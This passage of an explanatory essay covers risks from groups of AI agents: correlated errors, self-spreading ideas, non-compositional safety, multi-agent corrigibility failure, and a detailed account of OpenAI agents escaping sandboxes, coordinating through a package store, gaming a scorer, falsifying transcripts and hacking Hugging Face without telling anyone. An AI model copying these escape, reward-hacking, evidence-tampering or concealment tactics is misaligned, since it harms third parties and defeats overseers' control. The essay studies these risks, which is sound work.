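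However, removing links also removes a way for agents to catch mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures error amplification by dividing a group's error rate by that of a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites measured amplification of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator.

A group of agents can have a higher error rate than a single agent even when no error spreads between them. If twenty agents each do one part of a job and each independently errs 1% of the time, at least one part is wrong in 18% of jobs, which is 18 times the error rate of one agent on one part. A coordinator can lower this rate by checking the parts before combining them.

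A central agent can therefore filter out its workers' mistakes but pass its own on to all of them. In the invoice system, the verifier might catch an executor's misreading, but a mistake in how the orchestrator divides the batch affects everything the other two agents see. A company that can add only one extra check should probably put it on the orchestrator's output.

### Agents that make the same choice

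Agents can fail in the same way without exchanging any messages. Anthropic notes that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context. When these are the same or similar, agents tend to act alike, even if they have a huge range of possible actions. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, and all 18 named it "mvp-game-loop".

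Identical choices do more damage than identical names when agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

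Asking more often may help one agent get ahead, but not when every agent does it. People overload ticket sites in much the same way. The run shows how much harm identical choices can do. Anthropic reports no comparison with a mixed group of models, so we can't tell how much of that harm came from the agents sharing a model.

Letting agents communicate does not necessarily make their behaviour more varied. Anthropic asked agents in a group that could message one another to each build something impressive on their own. More than half chose either a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. Agents could also communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by betraying others but do better if everyone cooperates. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed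 one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

The shared cause can also lie in the agents' surroundings. Anderson gives the example of a codebase that all of an AI company's agents read. Something in it that leads one agent to misbehave could affect all of them at once. A wrong account number in a shared supplier record would likewise affect all the invoice agents, even if each ran on a different model.

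### Different models, same errors

Buying models from several developers helps a company avoid correlated failures only if the models fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

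In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

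Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone and the test can be faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

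Shared errors make it harder for one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that graders overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company. A grader marks a mistake as correct when it makes the same mistake itself, so a verifier that misreads invoices in the same way as the executor will approve the executor's wrong payments.

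Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models loses through shared errors. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had given. Kohli then used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

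k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing models from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors, but on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Using different models as monitors, as Anderson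 recommends, could still help, but choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

Tests in other fields show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

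A model can be confident in a mistake that other models also make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) selected one model's most confident grading errors and gave the same cases to language models. The language models repeated the wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts, compared with about half expected from their usual grading habits.

### Three checkers that are worth fewer than three

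Suppose the invoice company has three verifiers, and a wrong payment goes through only if all three miss it. Each misses 10% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1% of wrong payments (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so 10 out of 10,000 would get through.

Now suppose a fifth of each verifier's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a shared model or a wrong supplier record. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this. If p is the chance that one checker misses an error and β is the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that all three miss it is approximately

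βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The first part is the chance that all three checkers miss an error together because of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that they all miss it separately. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the result is 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205. About 205 of the 10,000 wrong payments now get through, roughly 20 times as many as before.

The table gives the chance that every checker misses an error, for different numbers of checkers.

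| Share of misses with a common cause | One checker | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

Adding checkers soon stops helping, because no number of them can bring the chance that they all miss an error below βp. When 20% of misses have a common cause, going from three checkers to five prevents only about 5 more wrong payments in 10,000. Cutting that share to 10% while keeping three checkers would prevent nearly 100 more.

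The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not estimate β, which is the share of one checker's misses that come from a cause that makes the others miss too. Kohli's results come closer to an estimate. The average judge was wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51, so about 16% of an average judge's errors fell on items that every judge got wrong. Independent judges would almost never all have been wrong on the same item. Kohli's items were ambiguous sentences rather than invoices, but the results suggest that a common cause behind a fifth of all misses is not an extreme assumption.

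### Can harmful ideas spread between agents?

Agents can also pass on goals and beliefs. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to spread them. To create such ideas, the researchers had a language model write many versions, kept those that spread best, and had the model write new versions of those. They then planted the results in groups of agents.

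In one test, one agent held an idea and could message five others that were working on a programming project. When the idea was about protecting whales, it spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which abandoned the project and planned software for translating whale calls instead. Harmful ideas generally spread less well. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash took up the idea that AI should dominate people, but those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

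A second test followed ideas through a long chain of meetings. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages, then lost their context and kept only their files. Some of the planted messages told agents to take an action, such as deleting a user's files under the pretext of tidying a shared machine. Agents that had copied such a message into their standing instructions passed it on successfully in 55% of meetings. The rate was only 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because they never brought the subject up. At 55%, a message keeps spreading if each carrier meets at least two new agents, since 2 × 0.55 is more than 1.

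Ideas often changed as they spread. One that began as support for American dominance became concern for the stability of the Linux computers the agents ran on. The versions that lasted usually included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risk easy to reduce at present. A short warning in an agent's instructions about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, even when the researchers bred new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the agent carrying the idea to delete it. On a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, messages that relied only on persuasion did not spread. On the real network, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign of great success.

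Susceptibility to the action messages also varied by model, and capability alone did not explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the messages from its own instructions and warned other agents about them. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results are less reassuring about ordinary mistakes. Agents with a job to do often forgot to pass an idea on, which protected the group. But a wrong invoice amount gets passed on as part of the job, because the next agent needs an amount to do its work. Warning agents about self-spreading ideas would not make them suspect the amount either.

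Ideas that nobody planted may also behave differently from planted ones. Anderson, who thinks bad behaviour spread from agent to agent at OpenAI in 2026, suggests that realistic spread may simply be hard to simulate. Some influence may not be visible in the messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues in which harmless-looking conversations containing specially selected words changed which animals other agents preferred. Anderson expects this kind of influence to be much harder to filter or monitor.

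## Can a group of well-behaved agents behave badly?

A company can correct every faulty agent it finds and still have a faulty group. Suppose the invoice company can afford to pay out €20,000 a day and gives each of three executors a daily limit of €10,000. If each executor pays out €9,000 on the same day, the company overspends by €7,000 even though all three have kept to their limits.

A property composes if the group has it whenever every member has it. "Never emails anyone outside the company" composes, because a group of agents can send an email only if one of its members does. "Stays within budget" doesn't, because no single executor controls the total spending. The company could limit each of three executors to a third of a €20,000 budget, but an executor with an €8,000 invoice would then have to stop even if the other two had nothing to pay.

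Permissions can also combine. Suppose one agent can edit suppliers' bank details but can't make payments, and another can pay approved suppliers but can't edit their details. Neither agent alone can send money to a stranger's account, but together they can if the first enters a wrong account number and the second pays it.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. Its method starts with a set of capabilities, adds everything they jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. This process may reach a forbidden result from two agents' combined capabilities even if it never does from either agent's capabilities alone. The smallest example has two permitted capabilities and a forbidden one that requires both.

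Security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, as Spera acknowledges. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% had a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, such as issuing an itinerary once both the flight and the hotel are booked. The check also works only if somebody has listed the forbidden results and the combinations that lead to them. Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method.

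These examples concern what agents are able or allowed to do. One might expect an agent's judgement, such as its willingness to refuse a harmful request, to carry over to a group more reliably, because a group of careful agents has several chances to notice a problem.

### Profit and ethics in AI organisations

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", in which agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. They tested five models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025.

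A simulated consultancy received ten client requests for business plans, each modelled on conduct for which a US federal agency had taken action against a real organisation or person. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority communities who often extended their loans or paid late fees. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal.

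Seven models from different developers graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on two scales. The ethics scale covered topics such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy, and followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave. For the business scale, each model played a sceptical client who wanted specific, profitable plans with quick results.

The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager agent divided the work among coding agents. One task was to build a system for recommending news articles. Its business score depended on how many views the top 50 articles received, and its ethics score on how many of them were misinformation. The other task was to develop a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy was scored on cost per patient and on the share of sepsis cases it missed. These scores could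 be calculated without a model as grader.

In both settings, organisations running on Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Asked to help the bank, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans and financial education. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation proposed finding postcodes where households earned less than $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping a file of business justifications to show regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

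Refusals averaged 6.86 for ethics, which explains about 22% of the gap. With refusals removed, single agents still led by 2.27 points. That figure is somewhat too high if single agents mostly refused the worst requests, because their remaining proposals would then be responses to milder ones.

The business scale also gave a lower score to any proposal that switched to a "more generic or ethical problem". A single agent that declined to exploit the bank's customers therefore lost business points for declining, which explains some of the organisations' greater "effectiveness".

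### How the objections disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main reasons for the gap. One was that narrow subtasks left out constraints on the whole job, much as handoffs lose conditions. An agent asked only for financial projections produced them without asking whether the loans were fair. A single agent given the whole request almost always considered the ethics.

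Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. In the consultancy, dividing up the work was just the normal way to organise it.

The news task shows that agents working on the same job can produce parts that contradict each other. In one run, a single agent's program lowered the rank of articles that looked like misinformation, and 20% of its top 50 articles were misinformation. In the corresponding team run, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first, and 88% of the team's top 50 were misinformation.

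The team's articles also got more views than the single agent's, 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million, but this doesn't show that the team sacrificed accuracy for profit. Its ranking formula gave a weight of 70% to the misinformation score and 30% to the model's confidence, and did not include views. The extra views were a side effect of a mistake, and "less aligned" is a misleading description of a team whose members had failed to compare their work.

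The second reason was miscoordination. In the consultancy, agents that did not consider the ethics often ignored emails from agents that did. In one news run, a coding agent that had received no instructions about misinformation devised a method that maximised it, then asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved this one without mentioning the conflict.

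Helpfulness may also have contributed. Consultancy agents that noticed an ethical problem often added a caveat or a compliance plan but left the harmful proposal in place. Shen and colleagues suggest that training agents to be helpful also makes them accommodating towards other agents.

Some agents refused. The others then stopped emailing them and sent their work to colleagues who were still taking part. The agent that put the proposal together therefore heard mainly from willing colleagues and was less likely to refuse the client. A refusal that would stop the job if one agent were working alone may not stop it in an organisation, where other members can carry on.

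The invoice system could lose an objection in the same way if the orchestrator passed each refused invoice to another executor. Suppose each of three executors independently refuses a suspicious invoice 90% of the time. A single executor would pay it 10% of the time. If the orchestrator tries each in turn until one agrees, the chance of payment is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Adding executors would make the system less safe, even though each is as careful as before.

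### Does the gap depend on the model?

Reorganising the agents made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups, and hubs where one agent connected the rest. The number of agents told to ignore ethics mattered most, and that is a problem of bad instructions or misuse. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored roughly 0.75–0.85 for ethics on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.95 for single agents.

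The choice of model made a much larger difference. The table shows the results when agents were not told to ignore ethics, with differences on the same 0–1 scale.

| Model | How organisations compared with single agents |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics lower by 0.48 in the consultancy, 0.14 on news and 0.15 on sepsis |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics lower by 0.05 in the consultancy and 0.01 on sepsis; no significant narrowing of the gap on news |
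| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gaps in the consultancy broadly like those of Opus 4.1, but similar business scores |
| GPT-4.1 | Both scored low on ethics, and single agents were at least as effective |
| GPT-5-mini | Often less effective, because agents failed to send emails or format them correctly |

The title of the researchers' blog post, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, fits these results better than the paper's, which has "are" instead of "can be".

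With Opus 4.5, the organisations' business advantage in the consultancy also almost disappeared, falling from 0.55 to 0.06. This suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from writing plans that a single agent would have refused to write or would have softened. Shen and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 had extra safety training for agents, because Anthropic had tested it on tasks involving email. But organisations of Opus 4.5 agents still produced some very unethical proposals on two tasks, about a car plant and an election. The gap could be smaller or larger for the several newer models Anthropic has since released.

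The gap doesn't seem to be an artefact of using models as graders. Paid volunteers rated 74 of the Opus 4.1 proposals without knowing whether a single agent or an organisation had written them. They were told to judge what each plan would do if a company followed it, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a 0–1 scale, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the models gave 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so the ratings don't show how much people would agree with one another.

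A more serious limitation is that Shen and colleagues designed every task to set profit against ethics. Their results show that a group may give in to a temptation that a single agent resists, but not that groups give worse advice on ordinary requests. Giving in also isn't unique to groups. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a widespread trade-off between completing a task and following the rules when agents are under pressure from simulated superiors and urgent deadlines.

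Zhao and colleagues also argue that compliance has to be judged from the whole process, because a final answer doesn't show whether an agent checked its authorisation. Shen and colleagues scored only finished proposals and programs, so a consultancy that ignored its objectors but happened to write a decent proposal would have scored well.

It is also unclear which feature of an organisation lowers the ethics scores, because replacing one agent with a consultancy changes several things at once. A closer test would keep the consultancy the same but forward every refusal to the communication director. If the scores then rose to the single-agent level, sidelining objectors would be the main cause.

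### Agents that wait for permission only when alone

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A group in which every agent waits for permission is under human control. But agents that are corrigible individually may not form such a group, because an agent that waits when it is alone may not wait when another agent is also making a choice.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual model of when a single agent defers to a human. The agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the human knows the true value, the human allows the gain and blocks the loss, so waiting is worth 5 on average. An agent that wants what the human wants, but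 is unsure what that is, therefore does best by waiting.

Real overseers make mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the human usually chooses the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value. The agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. They prove that the agent waits exactly when

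|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

An agent that is nearly certain has little to learn from the human, and an error-prone human makes waiting less valuable. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking when μ is above that range and switches itself off when μ is below it.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each agent can launch its campaign despite the marketing manager's off switch, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and the firm's profit is the average of what each would earn alone, weighted by budget share. Both agents want the firm to profit, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Both σ and β are 1.

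The table gives what the agents expect from each combination of choices, with Agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 scraps its campaign, Agent 1 does better by waiting than by launching (0.49 against 0.48). The same is true of Agent 2 when Agent 1 scraps, so each agent would pass a corrigibility test if tested alone. But Agent 1 does better by launching if Agent 2 either waits (0.41 against 0.39) or launches (−0.10 against −0.18). Once Agent 1 launches, Agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). The only outcome in which neither agent can do better by changing its own choice is that both launch without asking.

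Agent 1 launches because the manager might otherwise run only the second campaign, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. Launching ensures that at least 40% of the budget goes to the campaign it favours. The agents disagree about what is good for the firm, but neither is selfish or wants to escape control.

The proof depends on how much an agent's action adds to the result, given what the other agent does. If the profits of the two campaigns added up, the first campaign would add the same amount whether or not the second ran. Agent 1 would then face the same choice as it does alone, so it would still wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when values add up like this, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together, for any number of agents.

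With a shared budget, the contribution changes. Let u₁ and u₂ be the profits that each campaign would make alone. If the second campaign is already running, adding the first changes the firm's profit by

(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48, or 0.384. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32, so Agent 1 would wait only if the expected contribution were 0.16 or less. Sharing the budget has reduced Agent 1's uncertainty more than its expected gain. The options are also closer in value, so the manager is more likely to choose the wrong one.

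Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break corrigibility. But the agents also have to disagree enough for this to happen. If 0.48 is lowered in the same calculation, launching together remains stable only while the number is above 0.3.

Agents can produce a bad outcome without disagreeing about values if each expects the other to act first. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is therefore better if the other system waits, but acting is better if the other system acts. Two systems that would prefer to wait can still both act because neither trusts the other to hold back.

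The mathematics is sound, but it describes idealised agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and calculate expected values exactly. It does not show how often language models would behave this way, but it does show that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee that they will wait as a group. The problem also requires agents that can act without permission. If only the manager's account could launch a campaign, neither agent could launch one first, whatever it expected the other to do.

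### Can a group do what its members cannot?

Groups may also have abilities that their members lack, and Anderson says these can include dangerous ones. This matters for a threat model because builders may decide which safeguards they need by testing what one agent can do.

In the search for software flaws described earlier, Anthropic's 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with the smaller budget it would have found about 64, about three times as many as the separate agents.

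The two methods also covered different code. The separate agents were told to search particular core directories, while the group could search anywhere in the 15 projects and made about half of its discoveries outside those directories. Without those discoveries, the group found about 32 flaws and the separate agents found 21, using the same number of tokens. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this basis. With only one run of each, this difference could be due to chance, although the group's token count also includes tokens it spent searching other code.

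Most of the apparent advantage thus came from a larger budget and a wider choice of where to look. Cooperation adds little when a flaw lies in one piece of code, because an agent that reads that piece can find it without help. The freedom to choose may still have helped. The cooperating agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and searched where they expected to find those flaws easily. To measure what cooperation itself contributed, Anthropic would need to give 45 separate agents the same freedom and budget, but no shared forum.

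The two methods had only 12 discoveries in common. The separate agents found nine flaws that the group missed, even though the group used about four times as many tokens. Together the methods found 275 flaws, so somebody who wanted to find as many as possible would use both.

For a threat model, the total amount a group of agents does can matter more than how much it does per token. If a company runs 45 agents overnight, they can examine far more code than one agent could, even if they never exchange a message. According to Anderson, developers' published safety reports contain almost no tests of groups of agents. The exceptions are some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and the competitive version of Vending-Bench.

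Anderson also expects cooperation to help more in a real attack than in a search for separate flaws. Several agents can do more before defenders respond, and an agent that finds one weakness can ask another to look for a second that makes the first usable. Anthropic's experiment counted flaws individually, so it would not have measured any advantage from combining them.

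## What happened when OpenAI's agents began to coordinate unasked?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to. OpenAI had set them up to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another and began to share discoveries and divide up work. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

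### Notes in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Agents often need standard software packages, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes them. Many sandboxes shared the same package store, which could fetch packages from the internet even though many of the agents were not allowed internet access.

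On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried to reach the internet through the package store. The attempt failed but left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

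Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board. This first board did not require a break-in, because the agents used the ordinary credentials OpenAI had given them. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, helped partly by what they had read on the board. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet through the store.

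On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy traffic brought the store down on 4 July. Staff found signs of the takeover, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which erased the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. Testing resumed on 7 July.

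### From a request for help to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the rebuilt store, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

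The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents passed this belief on to new arrivals, and hundreds of them spent the next few days trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. This was an error cascade, because the mistake spread from agent to agent, but it was also a correlated failure, because some agents had each made the same mistake from reading the same paper.

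The group tried to replace the test programs with easier ones, alter the records of their own runs and interfere with the scoring. On 9 July, a second agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began to organise the others. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often handed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 randomly picked agents had received work that traced back to this second agent.

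The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other test runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal data. Other agents repeated the attack, and hundreds abandoned what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

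In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it.

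OpenAI had not noticed the attack. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity linked to the package store. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and staff then began stopping the tests. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found during its investigation. Willison notes that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that this was how OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

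### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

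The group developed rules as it worked. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off, and vetoed plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some agents, usually with little budget left, agreed to experiments for the group's benefit that would probably make them fail their own tasks. "Recruiter" agents pressed the reluctant ones to keep their promises. One reluctant agent with a large budget left gave in, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

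Coordination often broke down, much as it did in the programming experiments. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another kept blocking a shared queue after others had asked it to pause. Several agents used very little data to predict when their machines would restart, and others changed their plans to suit a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

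Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments needed at least two agents, because one had to end its run while another waited to see what happened. But the group did not find a general way to cheat the scorer during the period studied. The investigators also could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

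The investigation had substantial limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that they were asked to look only at 7–13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from that week. The scope excluded the earlier message boards in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

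The records were also far too long for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, although an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. A second suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the change had been approved on the message board.

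While testing ways to fool the scorer, agents had inserted false entries into at least 96 of the transcripts used as evidence. The entries investigators found were all small and obvious, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, though the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The counts of messages and agents are fairly solid because the investigators could trace most messages to their authors, but the conclusions about motives are weaker.

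### Why agents joined and did not report it

To learn why agents joined the attack, the investigators had a model read the reasoning of 100 that joined during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
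| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly seeking solutions or records of other runs. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap because a record of another run could serve either purpose. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The difference matters for protecting a test, because locking away the answers would not have removed the reason most of these agents gave.

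Few agents mistook the attack for part of the task. Many noted that it was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Doubts did sometimes stop a particular tactic. In a group that was using stolen access, one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system.

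Some agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and decided to stay out. As in the simulated consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied, a refusal removed one worker but did not stop the work, and stopping it would have required an agent to tell a person.

None of the agents alerted people, and a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it, fewer than one in 200. One decided that it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to reach anyone, although they did not look for one. Some reported the problem to the message board instead, as if the board were in charge.

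### The causes OpenAI identified

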